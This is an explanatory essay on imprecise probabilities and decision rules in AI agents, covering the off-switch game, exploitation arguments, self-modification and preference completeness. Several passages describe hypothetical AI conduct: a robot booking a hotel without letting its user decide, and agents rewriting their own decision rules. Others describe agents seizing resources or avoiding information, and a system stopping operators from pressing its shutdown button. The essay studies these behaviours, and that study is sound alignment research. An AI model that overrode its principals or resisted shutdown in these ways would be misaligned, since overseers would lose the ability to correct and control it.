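An agent's attitude to information matters for the off-switch game, a proposal about how to control AI systems that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017. A robot aims to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person prefers. It can carry out an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person approve it or switch the robot off. The researchers proved that if the person decides rationally, proposing the action has at least as high an expected utility as the other two options. Proposing is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for the person.

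Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. In the table, Rob thinks every utility within the stated range is equally likely, and not booking has utility 0.

| Range of utility for Alice | Chance that Alice's answer is misleading | Book at once | Let Alice decide |
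|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| −10 to 90 | 0 | 40 | 40.5 |
| −10 to 90 | 2% | 40 | About 39.7 |

In the first row, Rob thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. In the second row, he is already 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, so asking her gains very little, and a small risk of misunderstanding is enough to reverse the choice. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, letting her decide is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Her answer might be misleading because the line is noisy, she is lying, or she doesn't know what she wants. If Rob were even more confident, a smaller chance of error would be enough.

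Good's theorem still holds here. Rob would be willing to hear Alice's opinion if it could then decide for itself, but with a 2 per cent chance of error it would book the hotel whatever she said. Letting her decide, however, means giving up the option of overruling her. Neth points out that whether Rob's refusal is reasonable or alarming depends on whether its prior beliefs are reasonable. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying an AI system's goals exactly, but they would have to get its prior beliefs about people right instead.

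Neth also argues that a robot might not value information. It might be unsure whether it will update correctly, which is reasonable because exact updating is often too hard to compute. It might give extra weight to bad outcomes, or have imprecise credences. But imprecision alone doesn't change the robot's choice in the original game. If Alice's answers are always right, letting her decide gives Rob the hotel's utility when that is positive and 0 otherwise. No other option does better in any circumstance, so a maximin robot would also let her decide.

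Imprecision makes a difference when Alice's answers are hard to interpret. Suppose Rob thinks it exactly 50 per cent likely that she will like the hotel. Booking it is worth 60 if she does and −40 if she doesn't. Rob expects her to say only whether she feels the same about it as she did about last year's hotel or the opposite. If Rob's credence that she liked last year's hotel ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, either reply will dilate its credence that she will like this one, just as the informant's answer did. If Rob uses maximin, it will foresee that it wouldn't book after asking, so it will book without asking.

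Uncertainty about how often Alice's answers mislead has a similar effect. In the case where booking is worth 40, if Rob's credences in a misleading answer run from 0 to 0.1, letting her decide is worth between 36.4 and 40.5. A maximin Rob therefore books at once, and maximality permits this. Uncertainty about what Alice likes usually favours letting her decide. Suppose the hotel is worth 60 if she likes it and −40 if she doesn't, Rob's credences that she will like it run from 0.3 to 0.7, and her answers mislead 5 per cent of the time. Booking at once is then worth between −10 and 30. Letting her decide is worth between 15.7 and 39.3, and is better than booking at once under every distribution.

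One reply to Neth is that such failures may be rare. He answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences too often for anyone to be confident that failures are rare. Another reply is that designers should build systems that maximise expected utility. Neth grants that this is reasonable but thinks it has a drawback, because many people care about ambiguity and may want AI systems to share that attitude when acting for them.

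### Evidence too thin for one number

Before arguing against imprecision, Elga gives an example that makes it attractive. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An onlooker wonders whether the next object will be toothpaste. Credences of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.91 all seem arbitrary. No statistics cover such bags, and more computing power wouldn't help. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, a reply to Elga, attributes the growing popularity of imprecise models to the trouble precise ones have with agnosticism.

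Conflicting evidence can have the same effect. *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* (Galeazzi and Rich 2025) gives the example of a buyer who asks two friends how often a black-market trader delivers the goods. One says half the time and the other says 90 per cent. Both have plenty of experience, and the buyer can't tell whose is the better guide. Nothing the friends said supports a credence of 0.7, the midpoint, over 0.6 or 0.8.

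Imprecision also explains why a small improvement often fails to settle a hard choice, as with the rewrite. Suppose the onlooker can have a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste, or one that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The onlooker can't decide, and still can't when someone adds a dollar to the coin ticket's prize. If the onlooker's credences in toothpaste run from 0.1 to 0.8, the toothpaste ticket is worth between $10 and $80. The extra dollar raises the coin ticket's value from $50 to $50.50, which is still within that range. A defender of precision can reply that the onlooker does have a best estimate, or should have one, and hasn't worked it out.

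The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has defended precise credences in this spirit. He argues that "Knightian uncertainty", another name for ambiguity, is a label for several ordinary limits on what a reasoner knows. One is failing to think of the right hypothesis. A careful reasoner judging whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years leaves room for developments that nobody has imagined, and considers whether these would tend to help or hinder. If neither seems more likely, the reasoner keeps the same credence but expects it to change a great deal as events unfold. Such a reasoner will value new ideas and often delay decisions, without needing a credal set.

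Another limit is that people can't get exact numbers from their intuitions. Soares admits he would be uncomfortable guessing the year a particular Tyrannosaurus was born, let alone the minute. But if the world's survival depended on naming the minute that was as likely to come before the birth as after it, he would name one as best he could. He thinks every decision is a bet of this kind, because a person who declines to choose still ends up with some outcome.

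This shows that an agent needs some way to decide, but not that it needs a single credence. An agent with a credal set can also name a minute, without believing that the evidence favours it over the next. Soares accepts that maximin, unlike most talk of unmeasurable uncertainty, gives an agent a real alternative to maximising expected value. DiGiovanni's objection to assuming that unknown effects cancel out also applies to Soares's treatment of unimagined developments.

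A separate argument for precision concerns accuracy, which some philosophers measure by how close credences come to the truth. Miriam Schoenfield and others have shown that, on the usual assumptions, imprecise credences don't maximise expected accuracy. According to Galeazzi and Rich, other assumptions about what makes credences valuable can reverse this result.

### Which agents do better?

Galeazzi and Rich tried to find out how much imprecision costs in practice. They simulated a population of 200 agents on a grid of 400 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem came with payoffs between 0 and 100 and a random credal set. The main competitors followed three rules:

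- expected-utility maximisers, each of which received one distribution drawn at random from the credal set;
- maximin agents, which used the whole set;
- regret minimisers, which also used the whole set and chose the action whose expected utility could fall short of the best available by the least.

After every 50 rounds, the worst-performing tenth of the agents died, and the types that had earned the most were the most likely to replace them. Galeazzi and Rich ran each version 100 times, for up to 500 generations.

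| Setting | Most successful types |
|---|---|
| One agent, 3 actions | Regret minimisers |
| One agent, 5 or 7 actions | Expected-utility maximisers |
| Random games between two agents | Expected-utility maximisers overall, but the others often survived |
| Coordination games | Maximin agents or regret minimisers |

In a coordination game, each player does best by choosing the same action as the other, so agents with the same beliefs have an advantage. The maximin agents shared one credal set, while the maximisers had different credences. Galeazzi and Rich removed this advantage by giving all the maximisers the same credence for each game, but the maximisers still rarely survived.

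One of their examples shows why. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| Own action | Other player takes 1 | Other player takes 2 | Other player takes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

If the players have no idea what to expect, maximin agents take action 2, whose worst payoff is 1, and earn 12 with each other. Regret minimisers take action 3 and earn 13. Maximisers that happen to think action 1 likely take it and earn only 11, the lowest payoff of the three matching pairs. In other games, maximin agents and regret minimisers chose the same action, which gave both types more partners to coordinate with.

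The simulations compare a credal set with a single probability drawn from it at random. Nobody who defends precise credences recommends choosing them that way, and an agent that learned how the others played would soon have a better credence. The results therefore give little reason to reject precise credences based on good evidence. In the one-agent problems with 5 or 7 actions, though, agents did better even with a randomly drawn probability than with caution over the whole set. The simulations also left out series of offers like Elga's and any chance to buy or refuse information, so they don't measure the losses that those arguments describe.

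### Exploitation and the behaviour of advanced AI

Some people use arguments about sure losses to predict how AI systems will behave. They reason that advanced systems will avoid exploitation, and that an agent can avoid exploitation only by acting as though it maximises expected utility, so advanced systems will act this way. Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, argues that this reasoning fails, but that working out why helps us to model advanced systems.

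An agent can pass the test set by Elga's bets without being an expected-utility maximiser. A maximin agent that foresees both bets secures the guaranteed $5 from accepting both, as reliably as a precise agent would. But it can still prefer the known odds in Ellsberg's urn, a pattern that no single probability function fits.

Maximality gives less protection. Suppose an agent holds both bets, and someone asks it to give up Bet A for nothing and then Bet B. Giving up Bet A would replace a sure $5 with a bet worth between −$7.50 and $10, which maximality permits. It then permits the agent to give up Bet B, so the agent may lose a sure $5. But maximality also permits the agent to keep both bets, so exploitation is possible but not certain.

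An agent can also be exploitable in principle but lose little in practice. Somebody could charge a maximin agent nearly 10 for not telling it whether the coin agreed with X. They would need to know the agent's credal set, have the information, and be able to make the agent listen if it didn't pay. Galeazzi and Rich draw a similar distinction between exposure to a sure loss and the losses an agent should expect in its environment. A system that regularly negotiates with capable opponents might often meet such offers, while one that controls a factory's heating might never meet any.

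## Whether an imprecise agent would make itself precise

If an imprecise agent expects to lose from its own choices and can rewrite itself, it could remedy this by replacing its credal set with a single distribution and maximising expected utility from then on. Omohundro (2008) predicted something close to this, arguing that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and to behave roughly like the rational agents of economic theory. If he is right, designers can't count on imprecision to last in a system that can remove it.

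### Omohundro's prediction

Omohundro's argument starts from conflicting goals. The *AGI-08 Talk* gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. The program has to decide how much each game matters before it can choose an action, and a utility function records those weights. An imprecise agent would also have to settle its probabilities. The prediction that it would make itself precise needs four premises.

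1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another plan open to it.
2. A capable agent will notice this and be able to rewrite itself.
3. It can prevent such losses only by becoming an expected-utility maximiser.
4. The losses are large enough to justify the rewrite.

Most critics attack the third premise. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) traces it to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from the absence of exploitable weaknesses. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness by assuming that preferences without cycles rank every pair of options. No utility function represents the preferences of an agent that can't compare keeping its program with rewriting it, even though those preferences contain no cycle.

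### Agents that want a middling result

Stuart Armstrong has described a class of agents that generally don't turn themselves into maximisers, even though they have exact credences. Such an agent wants its expected utility to fall within a certain range, so it doesn't always prefer a higher value.

Suppose the range is 4 to 6, and three actions have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. If it has to fix its policy in advance, it has eight policies to choose from.

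| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

Only the policies in the top two rows reach the range, and both make cyclic choices. The policy in the top row, for example, picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No utility function ranks the actions this way, so the agent would miss its target if it became a maximiser with strict preferences among the three actions.

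If the agent can wait, it doesn't need a circular policy. It can take the 5 whenever that is available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But if the actions were worth 0, 4 and 11, waiting might leave it with only 0 and 4, so it would want to rewrite itself beforehand to follow a circular policy. Armstrong considers the design highly unstable, although it usually changes into something other than a maximiser. For a satisficer, by contrast, a maximiser is always an acceptable successor, because extra expected utility never takes the satisficer below its target.

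Armstrong's agent may still act drastically. A plan with an even chance of seizing everything (utility 10) or wasting every opportunity (utility 0) has an expected utility of 5. The agent has no reason to prefer a modest plan, and unlike a quantiliser it has no list of ordinary actions to stay close to. One critic suggested that it would also gather resources without limit to be surer of staying in its range. Armstrong replied that it doesn't need to, because the target is an expectation and already allows for failure, but that nothing stops it from doing so. The agent may also avoid information, for example by not watching a recording that would settle a question and move its expected utility out of the range.

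### Choosing how to choose

Agents could also test their decision rules by applying them to the choice of a rule. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if an agent that uses it to choose a theory for future decisions is permitted to choose the same one. Otherwise the theory is self-undermining, and Pettigrew argues that it can't be correct, because if a theory correctly identified the permissible options, using it could hardly be impermissible.

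Pettigrew thinks this test is fairer than arguments from sure losses. Those arguments show that a rule does badly in one series of choices, but it may make up for that in others. Judging the rule overall requires weighing its failures against its successes across situations, which is what a decision theory is for. He therefore uses each theory to weigh its own failures and successes.

In his main cases, the agent will face two options whose utilities depend on which of two states is actual. The utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every combination of utilities is equally likely.

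| Theory | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Passes |
| Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility | Fails for every departure from risk neutrality that he tried |
| Maximin over a credal set | Fails for many credal sets |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | Fail for many credal sets |
| Expected utility at the midpoint of the agent's range | Passes |
| Maximin or Hurwicz's rule applied to outcomes, without any probabilities | Passes |

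Expected utility passes because, in any problem, it picks the option that is best by the same credences the agent uses to judge the rule. This holds for any distribution over future problems, provided the agent's choice doesn't affect which state is actual. The midpoint rule passes because it is expected utility with a precise credence.

A decision theory that recommends replacing itself doesn't always recommend expected utility instead. Buchak's agent adjusts the probability of getting at least each amount, for example by squaring it. Pettigrew found that an agent that squares these probabilities and has a credence of 0.3 in one of the states would prefer to use a power between 1.2 and 2. It would make itself less cautious, but would rather stay as it is than become risk-neutral. An agent that takes the square root, and so favours risk, would prefer risk neutrality to its present attitude.

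The rules for complete ignorance pass fairly easily. A maximin agent, which judges by the worst outcome, may face two options that both give 0 in the actual state. Every decision theory has this worst case, so none looks better to the agent than maximin. Pettigrew shows that these rules still pass if they also forbid any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

### Why imprecise rules undermine themselves

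A simpler case than Pettigrew's shows what goes wrong for imprecise agents. Suppose an agent's credences in rain run from 0.4 to 0.6. Someone will offer to sell it a ticket that pays 1 unit of utility. A fair coin will decide whether the ticket pays if it rains or if it doesn't, and the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

A maximin agent buys only at prices below 0.4, because the chance that the ticket pays might be as low as that. Maximality also permits either choice at prices from 0.4 to 0.6, where we can suppose the agent tosses a coin. The midpoint rule buys below 0.5. If an agent buys whenever the price is below x, its expected gain is

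gain = x/2 − x²/2

The agent's credence in rain doesn't appear in this formula because one kind of ticket pays exactly when the other doesn't. The midpoint rule gains 0.125, while maximin and maximality with the coin tosses each gain 0.12. These figures are the same under every distribution in the credal set. An agent that follows any of the imprecise rules should therefore prefer the midpoint rule.

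If the agent's credences run from 0.5 − h to 0.5 + h, it loses h²/2 by being imprecise. The loss is only 0.005 here, where h = 0.1, but rises to 0.125 if the agent knows nothing about the rain (h = 0.5). A slightly imprecise agent might reasonably decide that avoiding so small a loss doesn't justify the effort of rewriting itself or the risk of a bug.

The result also depends heavily on which decisions the agent expects. If it will be offered only tickets that pay in rain, maximin gains at least 0.08 and the midpoint rule might gain as little as 0.075, so a maximin agent should keep its rule. If an agent that follows maximality knows that a rain ticket will cost exactly 0.45, buying is worth between −0.05 and 0.15, and tossing a coin to decide is worth half as much. Neither is better under every distribution, so maximality permits the agent to keep its rule.

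Pettigrew tried a few problems with three options or three states, and the imprecise rules failed there too. But he gives even his imprecise agents an exact probability distribution over the problems they will face. This assumes a lot of precision, since an agent that can't give an exact probability of rain tomorrow will seldom have one for every decision it might face. If the agent's credal set also included a distribution on which the price is certain to be 0.45, no other way of choosing would be better than its coin tosses under every distribution in the set, so maximality would pass the test.

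### Fixing a plan instead of a belief

A far-sighted maximin agent can compare complete plans for the ticket offer and pick the one with the best worst case, so it doesn't have to adopt the midpoint rule. When both kinds of ticket are possible, the best plan is to buy at prices below 0.5, as a precise agent with a credence of 0.5 would. When only rain tickets are possible, it is to buy at prices below 0.4, as a precise agent with a credence of 0.4 would. The agent's beliefs about rain are the same in both cases. If it had replaced them with a credence of 0.5, it would have done worse by its present standards when only rain tickets were possible.

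In both cases the agent behaves as though it had one particular distribution from its credal set, the least favourable distribution, under which the best plan earns the least. To see why this happens in general, let G be the most that any plan can guarantee over the whole credal set. The maximin plan earns at least G under every distribution. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, under suitable conditions, there is a distribution under which no plan earns more than G. The maximin plan must earn exactly G under that distribution, so it is one of the best plans for it.

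In problems with finitely many plans and outcomes, a maximin agent's choice is best under some distribution in its credal set if the set is closed and convex and the agent can choose between plans at random. A closed and convex set includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. If the set contained only 0.4 and 0.6, the agent would still buy both kinds of ticket below 0.5, but it would then seem to have a credence of 0.5, which is outside the set. Without randomisation, the agent may choose something like the generalist program, which isn't best under any distribution.

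The maximin plan is optimal under the least favourable credence, but other plans can be optimal under it too, and they may lack the maximin plan's guarantee. In the earlier choice between specialist programs, a maximin agent tosses a coin, which is worth 50 whatever the work turns out to be. The least favourable credence in arithmetic work is 0.5, at which each specialist is also worth 50. An agent that had really changed its credence to 0.5 would therefore be indifferent, and might install the arithmetic specialist, which is worth only 30 if the credence should have been 0.3. Changing its belief instead of its plan would thus lose the agent its guarantee of 50.

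The Complete Class Theorem is a related result from statistics. A policy for responding to observations is dominated if another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. As Thornley states the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them. It also covers only the agent's behaviour, so an observer could describe an undominated policy by a single distribution even if the agent had chosen it for its worst case across many distributions.

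An agent still has to carry out its plan, and Elga denied that a rational agent must follow a plan that no longer suits the agent. An agent that can rewrite itself can avoid this dispute by making its later choices follow the plan automatically. It could keep its credal set for decisions that the plan doesn't cover.

### Never settling for less than it has turned down

An agent that follows maximality may not need to rewrite its program. Suppose it has a patched version worth 61. It can keep this version or give it up for a later choice between the unpatched version, worth 60, and a rewrite worth between 50 and 80. Maximality permits giving up the patched version, since the rewrite might be better. It then permits taking the unpatched version, since the rewrite might be worse, so the agent can end up with 60 when it could have had 61.

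The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the pattern behind this example, which some philosophers use to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Thornley points out that nothing forces the agent into the loss, and that it can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the patched version can't take the unpatched one, so it has to go through with the rewrite.

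Thornley argues that an agent with this policy never has to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up options only if at least one later option is no worse than any of them. Suppose the policy rules out the unpatched version, and the agent likes the rewrite even less. By transitivity, it would then like both less than the patched version, so it wouldn't have given up the patched version.

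The same policy would make an agent that had refused Elga's Bet A accept Bet B, because ending up with nothing is worse than the sure $5 it could have had by taking both bets. Elga's objection to keeping plans applies here too, but Thornley is predicting how advanced systems will behave, and for that purpose it is enough that they have a good reason to adopt the policy. But the policy doesn't make the agent cautious. In the patch example, an agent that has taken the first step must go on to the most extreme option available.

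Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a formal rule. The agent may choose any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse at an earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. The result covers agents that follow the plan that looks best at each step and agents that work backwards from their later choices. For the first kind, he assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. His general framework allows for sets of probabilities, but he proves his results only for agents whose beliefs are precise and whose preferences are incomplete for other reasons. Thornley's argument doesn't have this limit, because it uses only the agent's preferences.

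Petersen also asks whether such a rule would gradually turn incomplete preferences into complete ones. He argues that it won't if the agent foresees all its options, because the rule never removes an option that was acceptable at the start. Unforeseen options can restrict the agent, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that its options form three groups, and that it can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Then, if its preferences are transitive and no chance events intervene, it will always be free to choose between at least three options, the best in each group.

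### The case for completing preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can usually gain by completing them. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change its topping only if both agree.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

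John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose that on 40 evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on another 40 they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat 40 mushroom pizzas and 40 anchovy ones, which gives David a total utility of 160 and John 120. If they agree to give up both vetoes, they eat 40 anchovy pizzas and 40 pepperoni ones, which raises David's total to 200 and John's to 160.

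If offers to replace anchovy came twice as often, David would lose too many anchovy pizzas, but the contract could let his veto lapse with probability one-half to keep their number the same. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a suitable random contract exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't compare either with some third option. An agent with such preferences would therefore want to commit to a more complete ranking, and would keep changing until a utility function fitted its choices.

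Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list its weak points. One is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. The argument also assumes that they have the same beliefs about which offers will come. This assumption is the most doubtful for an agent with a credal set, because the members of the committee differ in their beliefs. The rain tickets met the assumption, since every distribution agreed on the prices, and the agent did gain by changing its rule. Where the distributions disagree about future offers, there may be no contract that every member favours. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the members might restore the argument. They also allow that the agent may have to commit to a policy that responds to new information instead of committing to a fixed set of preferences.

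In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth says that Petersen's rule only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent picks one of several acceptable plans and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that picking a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the same agent might pick a different one if it faced the choice again. He adds that, given his results, the agent could not foresee any other plan being better by its own standards, and he asks for an example of a commitment it would want to make.

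The disagreement affects Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down. He wants a system to have no preference between futures in which people press its shutdown button at different times, so that it won't spend resources on influencing the button. Wentworth worries that such a system might happen to pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from interfering. Petersen agrees that incomplete preferences alone wouldn't prevent this and says that Thornley's proposal relies on further requirements. Both accept that an observer may see definite, goal-directed behaviour from an agent whose preferences were never complete.

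### What stability requires

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study which of its properties an agent will leave unchanged. They say a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them later. A property rarely tiles by itself. An agent might keep its credal set only because it also has a certain choice rule and can predict what it will do under that rule, in which case all three have to last.

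Their results concern expected-utility maximisers that have a single prior distribution and follow updateless decision theory. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays after heads. An agent that updated on seeing heads would refuse, and would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself before the toss.

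Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their proof assumes fairness, which means that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, as in Everitt and colleagues' model. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and is worth just as much. This argument seems to carry over to imprecise agents. If fairness holds under every distribution in a credal set, the two policies have the same expected utility under each distribution, so no rule that compares expected utilities can favour the one with self-modification. An imprecise agent that chooses a whole plan and keeps to it would then have no need to make itself precise.

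For an agent that decides one step at a time, Demski and colleagues also have to assume that it faces no coordination problem between its own choices. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button twice and can't remember its other choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses green the other time is below 1/3, it will press red, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would do better to rewrite itself to choose a whole policy.

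They also offer a theorem for agents that know which rule they will use later but not exactly what they will do. It allows only self-modifications that change a single later choice, and it assumes that the agent correctly judges the value of that choice before knowing what it will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and regard the assumption as rather strong.

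Fairness is also a strong assumption for real agents. If calculating with a credal set takes longer than calculating with one distribution, a precise program that made the same choices would leave more time for other work. An agent with limited computation might then drop its credal set, even if its imprecise choices had never made it worse off.

An agent with limited computation also has a reason not to fix a whole plan too early. Demski and colleagues note that its first beliefs can be almost arbitrary, because it hasn't yet had time to think. They would like the agent to act as though it had updated on its later reasoning whenever that is an advantage, but don't yet know how to build one that does. A credal set formed after little thought may likewise leave out the true distribution, and the plan with the best worst case over that set would then guarantee nothing.
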